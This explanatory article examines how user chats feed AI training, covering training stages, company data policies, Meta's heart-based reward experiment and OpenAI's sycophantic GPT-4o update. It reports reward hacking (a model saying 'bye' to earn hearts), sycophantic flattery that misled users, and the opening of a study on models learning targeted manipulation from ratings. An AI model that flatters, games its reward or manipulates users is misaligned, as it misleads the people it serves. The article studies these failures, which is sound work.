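# Do user chats improve frontier AI models? Conversation data and curated technical data in training

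## Where can a user's conversation enter the training of a model?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the coding assistants that programmers use, run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The companies that operate them hold very large numbers of user transcripts (records of conversations between users and a deployed model, with any ratings or edits the users left). Companies can train later models on these transcripts. Whether this helps a company with more users build more capable models depends largely on when in training the transcripts are used and what they add at that stage.

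### The stages of training

Training begins with pre-training, in which the network reads a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, explains that the resulting base model does not answer its user. Given a quiz question about one country's capital, it may continue with a question about another's, since quiz questions usually come in lists. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about senators, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

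Post-training covers everything after pre-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce example answers to a set of prompts. People or other models may write the examples. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting which data a developer has trained on, notes that the training error is usually calculated only on the answer's tokens, with the prompt serving as context. SFT on a transcript therefore usually trains the model to write the assistant's messages but not the user's.

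In the next stage, preference learning, a judge compares two or more answers to the same prompt, and developers train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for instance by running a test suite or comparing a number with the known answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why Mellum 2, a model released that year, was trained with RLVR rather than RLHF. A program could check the answer to every prompt the developers had, so they did not need to train a separate reward model, whose errors could have dominated the training signal.

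### How preferences become a score

A reward model is a model trained to predict how a judge would score an answer. Developers usually make one from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number. Its training material is preference data: records of which answer a judge preferred. The link between the scores and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

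P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The sigmoid of the difference, 1.5, is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a judge would choose A about 82 times in 100. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the judge's actual choice. If the judge chose A, the error is −log(0.82), about 0.20, and training barely moves the scores. If the judge chose B, the error is −log(0.18), about 1.70, and training moves the scores much more, bringing them closer together. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference matters. A high score also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is only the best of those shown, and that all of them may be wrong.

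RLHF then trains the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ).

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, p₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 2.0 and is as likely as it was under the starting model keeps its full score. A second answer scores 2.5 but is now a thousand times likelier than under the starting model. Its penalty is 0.1 × 6.9, or 0.69, which lowers its score to 1.81, below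 the first answer's. Developers need this penalty because the reward model only approximates the judges, and a model trained to maximize the reward score without limit ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the preferred and rejected answers directly and needs no separate reward model.

### One conversation and its uses

In a hypothetical conversation, a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The model replies that an ordinary dose is fine. The user objects that a pharmacist warned that taking both drugs raises the risk of bleeding, and clicks the thumbs-down button. In its second answer, the model advises against ibuprofen and suggests asking the pharmacist for an alternative.

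A developer can use this record in at least six ways. The user supplies the prompt in all of them, but only the rating and the correction necessarily include the user's judgement of quality.

The question alone can serve as a practice prompt. The model in training writes new answers to it, and a reward model or a paid labeller judges them. The developer can discard the old answer, the objection and the thumbs-down. No simple program can check advice about two drugs, so this prompt would not suit RLVR. If the user had asked how many days there are between 3 March and 17 April, a program could compare each attempt with 45. Such prompts are valuable because they come from real use. One of the principles Lambert lists for SFT is that the best prompts resemble the tasks the model will later face.

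Developers can turn the thumbs-down into a reward. It is explicit feedback, meaning a rating the user gives on purpose. It doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry formula well, because the formula needs two answers to one prompt and the user rated only one. Developers can instead train a model to predict the thumb itself, or use an algorithm designed for one-sided ratings. Some show users two answers side by side and ask which they prefer. Lambert notes that whether these choices are used for training or only for comparing models depends on the application. Preference data also seem to work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a close relative, though Lambert concedes that the need for this is not well documented. A thumbs-down on last year's model may therefore be of little use in training this year's, while the question about ibuprofen remains as useful as before.

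The objection is more informative than the rating, since a thumbs-down alone doesn't show whether the user disliked the facts, the tone or the length. Even without the click, the objection would count as implicit feedback, a signal inferred from behaviour. A labeller or another model can use it to write a better answer, which can become an SFT example or form a preference pair with the flawed one. This user was right about warfarin, but another user may "correct" a true statement, and a developer who accepts that correction without checking it trains the model towards the error.

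The model's own answers can also become imitation targets in SFT. Someone or something has to select the answers worth imitating, perhaps a user giving a thumbs-up, a labeller or an automatic filter. Lambert describes two common ways of handling long conversations, which count the training error on either the final answer only or every answer the assistant gave. If the assistant gave dangerous advice before reaching a sound final answer, counting every answer teaches the model the dangerous advice as well.

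The conversation can be kept out of training and used only as a test case. Developers put the question to each new version of the model and check whether the answer mentions bleeding. The person who writes that criterion is the judge, and the transcript affects the model only through what the developers decide after seeing the result. Users can also judge at this stage. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes trying a candidate model on a small number of users before launch and comparing thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

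Finally, a safety team can file the whole exchange as an example of harmful medical advice. The team may use it to train a classifier that detects such advice, or as a prompt paired with an answer that follows the company's rules. Those rules set the standard, and they can conflict with the user's rating, since someone who asks for help with something dangerous and gets it may well click thumbs-up.

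### InstructGPT: customers' prompts, labellers' judgements

The recipe that later work treats as canonical divided these roles sharply. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used SFT, a reward model and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, into a family of models called InstructGPT. Their prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, which developers use to send requests to its models, and from labellers, a team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI. The counts below are for the training sets.

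| Stage | Prompts from API customers | Prompts from labellers | Source of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1,430 | 11,295 | Labellers wrote the example answers |
| Reward model | 26,584 | 6,623 | Labellers ranked the model's answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | The reward model scored the answers |

Customers supplied about 11% of the prompts for SFT, 80% of those for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. The SFT figure somewhat understates their contribution, because the researchers made several training examples from a single labeller instruction by varying the sample cases in it. Customers never ranked anything. For each reward-model prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The roughly 33,000 prompts therefore produced at least 199,000 comparisons.

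A drawback of this arrangement, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the labellers had to guess what customers meant by their prompts. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and in most cases a single labeller judged each comparison. Customers influenced the result through what they chose to ask, but the paper describes it as alignment to the preferences of the labellers and of the researchers who wrote their instructions.

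That influence did depend on deployment, though only on a small scale. Customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so labellers had to write the first batch of prompts. In early 2021 OpenAI released a beta model trained on the labellers' demonstrations, and the instructions people typed into it became the later training prompts. The researchers took these only from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where customers repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI might train on their data. They excluded data from customers' own products, removed personal information from the training prompts and used at most about 200 from any one customer. For most of the project, customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees and leaned towards the company's own contacts.

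It is harder to say how much the customers' prompts contributed. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, on prompts from customers who had no part in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. They explain this partly by the collections' emphasis on tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers asked for, against 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. The result is evidence that realistic prompts help, but weaker evidence that they must come from users, since the SFT model, with nine in ten of its prompts from labellers, also did better than both. Some of the labellers' prompts were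 based on uses that customers had described in their waitlist applications, and a company can write such prompts without having its customers' transcripts if it knows what they use the model for.

The gains did not carry over to every kind of task either. Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training text back in. OpenAI still made InstructGPT the default on its API, as it announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

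Developers have since added RLVR to post-training. Lambert traces its development from Tülu 3 in 2024 to DeepSeek-R1. Tülu 3 used roughly a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and only ten thousand prompts with checkable answers, while DeepSeek-R1 centred its post-training on checkable problems. In 2026, several developers train a set of specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. According to Lambert, professional workforces still produce the datasets for the most popular models, and nobody outside the companies knows how they balance human and AI judgements. RLVR does not use a labeller's or a user's opinion of an answer, but a user's conversation can supply the problem if someone can add a way to check the answer.

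## What do AI companies say they do with users' conversations?

A developer needs permission before it trains on a conversation. Companies set out the terms in privacy policies, help pages and settings menus, along with how long they keep conversations and which customers they exempt. These sources provide most of the public evidence about user transcripts, though they show more about what a company may do than about what it does.

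### Six American developers in 2025

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies and related documents of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The Stanford researchers started from each company's main privacy policy in May 2025 and followed its links to pages about the chatbot. They also opened an account with each chatbot to collect the policies a new user would see. They labelled the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each reader's work.

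The researchers found that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that they may use chats for training and offered a way to opt out. Google and Meta wrote only that they could use them. Amazon's privacy policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, in which Amazon reserves the right to keep conversations and use them to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table lists Amazon's default as "not specified". Anthropic still required users to opt in when the researchers collected its policy, but they counted it with the other five because of a change it announced that August.

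Microsoft said it did not train on the contents of uploaded files, while Amazon, Google and OpenAI said they may. Microsoft was also the only company that described removing particular kinds of personal detail, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training.

King and colleagues found no details of how any of the developers stores and processes chats. They also found no details of whether developers train on a model's reasoning and its stored memories of a user as well as the visible messages. They could not clearly establish whether companies use someone's work in one product, such as Google Docs, to train another, such as Gemini. The information that companies did give was hard to assemble, and the researchers had to read six documents for OpenAI alone.

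### The terms company by company

Several developers revised their policies while the study was under way, so the table below dates each entry. Four entries are based on the companies' own pages: OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*; Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and *How long do you store my data?*; Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*; and a question-and-answer page from xAI (2025), the developer of Grok. The entry for Meta comes from King and colleagues. The entry for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, comes from a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk. That comparison covers only the default and cites DeepSeek's terms of use.

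| Developer and date of terms | Does it use consumer chats by default? | How to opt out | How long it keeps chats | Business and API customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Yes | Privacy portal or a setting; Temporary Chat | Some or all indefinitely, according to King and colleagues (May 2025) | Excluded unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic, December 2025 to July 2026 | Users choose in a setting; outside observers call it opt-out | The same setting; Incognito chats | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Outside the consumer training terms |
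| Google, October 2026 | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Turn the setting off; temporary chats | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have read | Work and school accounts may have different terms |
| Meta, May 2025 | Yes | No clear route | No fixed limit | Not part of the study, which covered consumer chatbots |
| xAI, May 2025 | Yes | "Improve the model" setting; Private Chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Excluded |
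| DeepSeek, July 2025 | Yes | – | – | – |

The defaults matter because, as King and colleagues note, most people never change them. In an earlier version of its notice, from March 2025, Google stated that the corresponding setting was on by default for adults, while users under 18 had to turn it on themselves. In some regions, people who use xAI's Grok without logging in cannot opt out, though this does not apply in the EU or the UK.

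A company can also hold fewer transcripts than its terms allow. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in one test Grok Build, a coding tool from xAI (by then called SpaceXAI), uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Elon Musk, the chief executive, then promised to delete all the user data the company had received up to that point.

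OpenAI says that if users who have opted out give feedback on a response, for instance with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it may train on the entire conversation. This rule appears on its help page as of June 2026, but not in the version on its main site, which OpenAI updated on 13 March. If the warfarin user from the earlier example had opted out and then clicked thumbs-down, OpenAI could train on the whole exchange, including the name of the medicine.

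Other companies have similar rules, which give them access to conversations that come with explicit feedback even when the user has kept all other conversations out of training. When someone with "Keep activity" switched off sends feedback, Google collects up to 24 hours of their preceding chats as context, along with any uploaded files, and can keep them for three years. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's identity and may train on it. xAI also reserves the right to train on feedback from people who have opted out.

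### Anthropic's change of 2025

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats unless users opted in or the chats were flagged for safety review. On 28 August, the company announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would ask everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could use their data. The choice covers ordinary chats and sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, under those plans.

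New users make the choice when they sign up. Existing users saw a pop-up window and had until 8 October to decide. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic had first planned for the new policy to take effect on 28 September, according to its change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The permission applies only to conversations that a user starts or resumes after giving it. If users later withdraw it, Anthropic stops using their old and new chats for future training, but it does not remove those chats from training runs in progress or from models it has already trained. Anthropic kept this control in its July 2026 policy.

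Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, meaning Anthropic may now train on conversations unless the user disables the setting. Anthropic asked every user, but according to Wheeler, someone who clicks through without changing anything has agreed to training. This default probably has a large effect on how many conversations the company receives.

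Anthropic gave two reasons for wanting the data. It said conversations would help it detect harmful content more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations, and would help future models improve at "skills like coding, analysis, and reasoning". *Anthropic Updates Consumer Terms to Allow User Data for AI Model Training*, a summary by the news aggregator Feedbagel, quotes Anthropic's more specific explanation that when a developer debugs code with a model, the interaction provides signals that help later models with similar tasks.

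This is plausible. A debugging session may contain an error message, a proposed fix and the result of running the program again, which show whether the fix worked. Most conversations about recipes or travel plans contain no comparable check. But Anthropic did not explain at which stage of training it would use the sessions, and it published no measurement with the claim, so the announcement is evidence only of what the company expected to gain.

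Anthropic extended its conversation retention period from 30 days to five years for users who allow training, partly to support model development. Keeping conversations longer could help because a difficult bug from an old session can still serve as a practice prompt for a new model, even if the ratings are no longer useful.

### Professional work outside the pool

Much professional work never reaches these archives, because companies exempt the customers who produce it. Anthropic's consumer terms do not cover Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or its API, including API access through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. OpenAI does not train by default on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API. The Future of Life Institute lists the enterprise version of Google's models as exempt too.

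By default, the training pool excludes work such as a bank's engineers using a coding assistant under a company contract, a law firm checking leases on an enterprise plan, or a hospital's software summarising patient records through an API. The people doing this work could often spot mistakes that a casual user would miss. The API exemption also covers consumers who use products built on an API. If a start-up builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's API, the start-up is OpenAI's customer, and its pupils' conversations fall under the API terms.

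Whether a company can train on a conversation depends on the type of account, not the kind of work. Anthropic's training data can include a freelance programmer's professional work in Claude Code on a Max plan, but not an employee's request for a birthday poem on a company account. OpenAI likewise may train on tasks that individuals give to Codex, its coding tool, unless they opt out. Training on what OpenAI calls full environments has a separate control in Codex, and changing the ordinary ChatGPT setting does not affect it.

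Business customers can agree to share more data. OpenAI lets API customers opt in, for example by giving feedback in the Playground, the web page where it collected the customer prompts for InstructGPT.

Because of these exemptions, a chatbot's number of users does not reliably indicate how much difficult work its developer can train on. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025, according to OpenAI figures that King and colleagues cite, but OpenAI does not train on most of what companies do with its models under contract. A smaller developer with many programmers on personal plans could conceivably collect more useful coding sessions than a larger one whose programmers mostly use company accounts.

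Developers may keep user data even when it is exempt from training. Axios reported that when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its 2026 models, it began retaining user data from them for 30 days to support its safety work, despite agreements with several enterprise customers to retain no data.

### Permission, training and benefit

A company's permission to train on conversations doesn't show that it has used them, or that using them improved its models. Discussions of chat data often treat these as the same thing. King and colleagues write in their abstract that the six developers "appear to" train on chats, but state it as a fact in their analysis. They assume that a company does what it says it "may" do unless it rules this out elsewhere. That is a sensible assumption for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but weak evidence that a particular model was trained on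 chats. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), a news article about the study, goes further and reports that companies feed users' inputs back into their models "to improve capabilities and win market share", though the study did not measure any effect on capabilities.

Some companies confirm that they train on users' conversations. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless users opt out, but does not specify how many conversations it uses or at which stage of training. Google gives more detail about one way it uses chats. Its reviewers read a subset of them, assess whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models' responses. This resembles how the work was divided between users and labellers for InstructGPT.

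Developers could settle the question for each model in its system card or model card, which describes the new model and how they tested it. King and colleagues point out that these documents are optional and have no standard form, and that no US rule required developers to disclose their sources of training data in them. California's Training Data Transparency Act was due to take effect in 2026, but the researchers expected it to achieve little because it requires only high-level summaries and is difficult to enforce.

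A privacy policy can allow a company to use conversations without revealing what the company actually uses. The *xAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is part of an index that scores developers on how much they disclose. xAI scored zero on all twenty questions about training data, including one that asks which of the developer's own products supplied the most user data for building the model. The assessors found a passage in xAI's privacy policy that allows it to use prompts, answers and ratings to develop and improve its service, but they gave no credit because the passage does not identify what xAI used. The index's sample answer is one sentence naming a chatbot and a social media platform.

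There is even less evidence of benefit. OpenAI tells users that sharing their content makes its models more accurate and improves their general capabilities and safety, and xAI also claims gains in capability and safety. Like Anthropic, they make these claims on pages explaining why users might share their data, and none of the three quantifies the benefit. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues criticise as an attempt to make people feel guilty about opting out.

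A developer could test such claims with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest. It would train the same model with and without user transcripts, then compare the two versions on mathematics, programming and everyday requests. To tell whether any improvement came from real users' conversations or just from more data, it would also need a third version, trained with the transcripts replaced by an equal number of prompts from paid writers or other models.

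## What happens when users' ratings become the reward?

Meta has run an experiment close to the missing ablation, for one kind of user data. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to users' ratings, including one with a weight of zero. They then gave each version to a separate group of real users and counted the ratings it received.

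### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold an answer to add a heart. Han and colleagues call this an implicit signal, but it is explicit feedback by the definition used above.

They chose hearts after comparing them with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as predictors of whether a new user would still be active 8 to 14 days after first trying the assistant. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These figures are adjusted for first-day usage and other factors. They can't show that the answers that earned hearts made people stay, since someone who already likes the product may well send more hearts and also come back.

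Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. To learn what earns one, the researchers trained a classifier on a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest prompt, the answer and a label showing whether it received a heart. A million random messages would have included only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers raised the share to 10%, or 100,000. Collecting 100,000 hearts from different messages would take roughly 100 million messages of ordinary traffic, or about 27 years for a service that handles 10,000 messages a day.

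A "no heart" label usually means that the user did nothing, so a correct answer that someone read and closed gets the same label as a bad one. The classifier therefore learns partly to recognise the situations in which people send hearts, regardless of the answer's quality.

Like thumbs, hearts also have the drawback of rating one answer at a time rather than comparing two. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons from Anthropic, discarded one answer from each pair and labelled the other as good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on full pairs. This is encouraging for single-answer ratings in general, but labellers had judged every answer in the dataset, so the test does not cover the problem of users who don't rate answers.

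The trained classifier was good at predicting which answers would get a heart. Given one answer with a heart and one without, both from conversations later than its training data, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

Han and colleagues then used the classifier as a reward. They started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already been through post-training, and they trained it on three tasks at once, each with its own reward model and its own prompts:

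- For helpfulness, the reward model came from annotators' comparisons, and the prompts were instructions and reasoning problems.
- For safety, it came from experts' judgements of harmful answers, and the prompts were attempts to provoke such answers.
- For hearts, it was the new classifier, and the prompts came from Meta AI's users.

The model wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and training made that answer more likely, again with a KL penalty. Every version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

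The live comparison was an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the A/B test results with scores on fixed sets of test prompts.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | about 1,280 (+28%) |
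| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to 280 extra hearts per million answers. In every version, more than 99.8% of answers received no heart, and the test did not directly measure what people thought of those answers. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Han and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval at about 187 to 374 extra hearts per million for the larger weight and 7 to 187 for the smaller. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user may have sent many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The smaller gain is close to the limit of what the test could detect.

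The researchers report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger. Those percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores matter, and adding 10 to every score would shrink the 16% to about 2%. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a better sense of the size. The first and last versions differ by 0.25, and for two answers with that gap, the formula predicts that a judge would choose the higher-scoring one about 56 times in 100. For the smaller weight the figure is 52, so the loss is moderate at the larger weight and slight at the smaller one.

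### A change of tone

Han and colleagues read the answers and found the clearest difference in tone. The versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but answer length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are also among the areas where people give them most often.

The classifier was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only marginally, and the researchers then relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

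The rise in goodbyes is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. People often send a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one, so the model learned to say goodbye more often. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version, and the one with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye to users who had shown no sign of leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, the model said goodbye each time.

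Saying goodbye is a fairly harmless way to exploit the reward, and it is easy to notice because it involves a specific word. A model that learned to agree with people would be harder to detect by counting words.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

That happened at OpenAI in April 2025, on a much larger scale. The company had long been training on users' preferences. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, as quoted on a personal web page, that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to this data. ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices. People involved in the training told the newspaper that pre-release versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. The report gives no scores, and its sources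 are anonymous. But it agrees with Meta's finding, and it is more direct evidence about capability than anything OpenAI has published about its users' ratings.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was markedly sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI acknowledged that the update also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the example of a user who, as a joke, proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal. The chatbot answered that the plan had potential. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided to withdraw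 the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI explained that during reinforcement learning it scores each answer on several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that the weights on these signals shape the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets the chatbot draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had likely amplified the shift.

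In an invented example, a student asks whether an essay is ready to submit, but its central calculation is wrong. An accurate answer points out the mistake, while a flattering one praises the essay and mentions the calculation only in passing. The primary reward is 2.0 for the accurate answer and 1.7 for the flattering one. A second reward model, trained on users' ratings, gives them 0.5 and 0.8. The total score is the sum of the two rewards, each multiplied by its weight.

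| Weight on primary reward | Weight on user ratings | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.10 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.08 |

In the first row, the accurate answer scores higher, and training makes it more likely. Raising the weight on ratings to 2.0 reverses the order, even though the answers are the same and neither reward model has become worse. The last row keeps the original weight on ratings but reduces the influence of the primary reward, which also reverses the order. OpenAI's account resembles a mixture of the second and third rows. OpenAI hasn't published the weights, so outsiders can't calculate how much each change contributed.

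Other accounts attribute more of the problem to ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, published on 29 April, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examining the update found a single cause: OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its later, more technical statement. That caution is reasonable because no comparison between the update and a version trained without the thumbs signal has been published. The lack of one also makes the episode weaker causal evidence than Meta's experiment.

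### Why the tests missed it

Before release, the update's results on OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the automated tests used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that several candidate versions reached A/B testing, and that the one OpenAI released, known internally as HH, stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

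Some of the company's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to the newspaper's sources, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and to validate users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI weighed these subjective doubts against the favourable numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

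The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because they largely measured users' approval, which OpenAI had already added to the training reward. If people reward flattery, a model trained to flatter will pass such a test more easily than an honest one. An independent check would have needed a different standard, such as expert review of the answers or a test built around claims that users get wrong.

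Users exposed the problem once the update reached everyone, largely by complaining in public. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, including user feedback, and acted within days. Users' objections and examples gave the company information that its own tests had missed.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after withdrawing the update, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had also described as too sycophantic. OpenAI chose it over an older version to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not connect those gains to user ratings.

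### Why people reward flattery

Controlled experiments suggest that the testers who liked HH were not unusual. Cheng, Lee and colleagues published a preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), and an extended version in *Science* in March 2026. On general questions about personal problems, the 11 chatbot models they tested endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average, although the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case.

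Cheng and colleagues tested how people respond to such answers in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and, in the two experiments for which the study gives a percentage, were 13% more inclined to consult it again about similar questions.

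Those same answers left people more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Willingness to repair the conflict was about 10% lower in the sycophantic group after the live conversations, and 21% and 28% lower in the imagined disputes. People often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or honest. A thumbs-up from such a user would be sincere, so a developer can't remove the bias by screening out careless or dishonest raters.

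The size of the preference for flattery is less certain than its direction. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the second chatbot to treat the user's conduct as unreasonable and morally unacceptable whatever the facts, so some of the difference in ratings may come from annoyance at unfair criticism. The imagined disputes compare flattery with accuracy better, because there the critical reply matched the forum's verdict. Participants still rated the sycophantic reply higher.

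The bias probably varies with the subject. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and much less often in software development and science. Where users' beliefs were at risk of distortion, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. Most of these users sought validation and built on it when they got it, and few checked what Claude told them against reality. Meta's hearts are concentrated on similar subjects, so a reward built from them would draw heavily on conversations in which users are least likely to notice an error.

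### Learning which users to manipulate

In laboratory conditions, models can learn worse strategies than flattery from ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model at the time, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. After each round of conversations, an algorithm designed for one-sided ratings trained the chatbot towards the responses the simulated users had rated highly. The chatbot had already been through safety training, and at the start it behaved well in nearly all of the situations.

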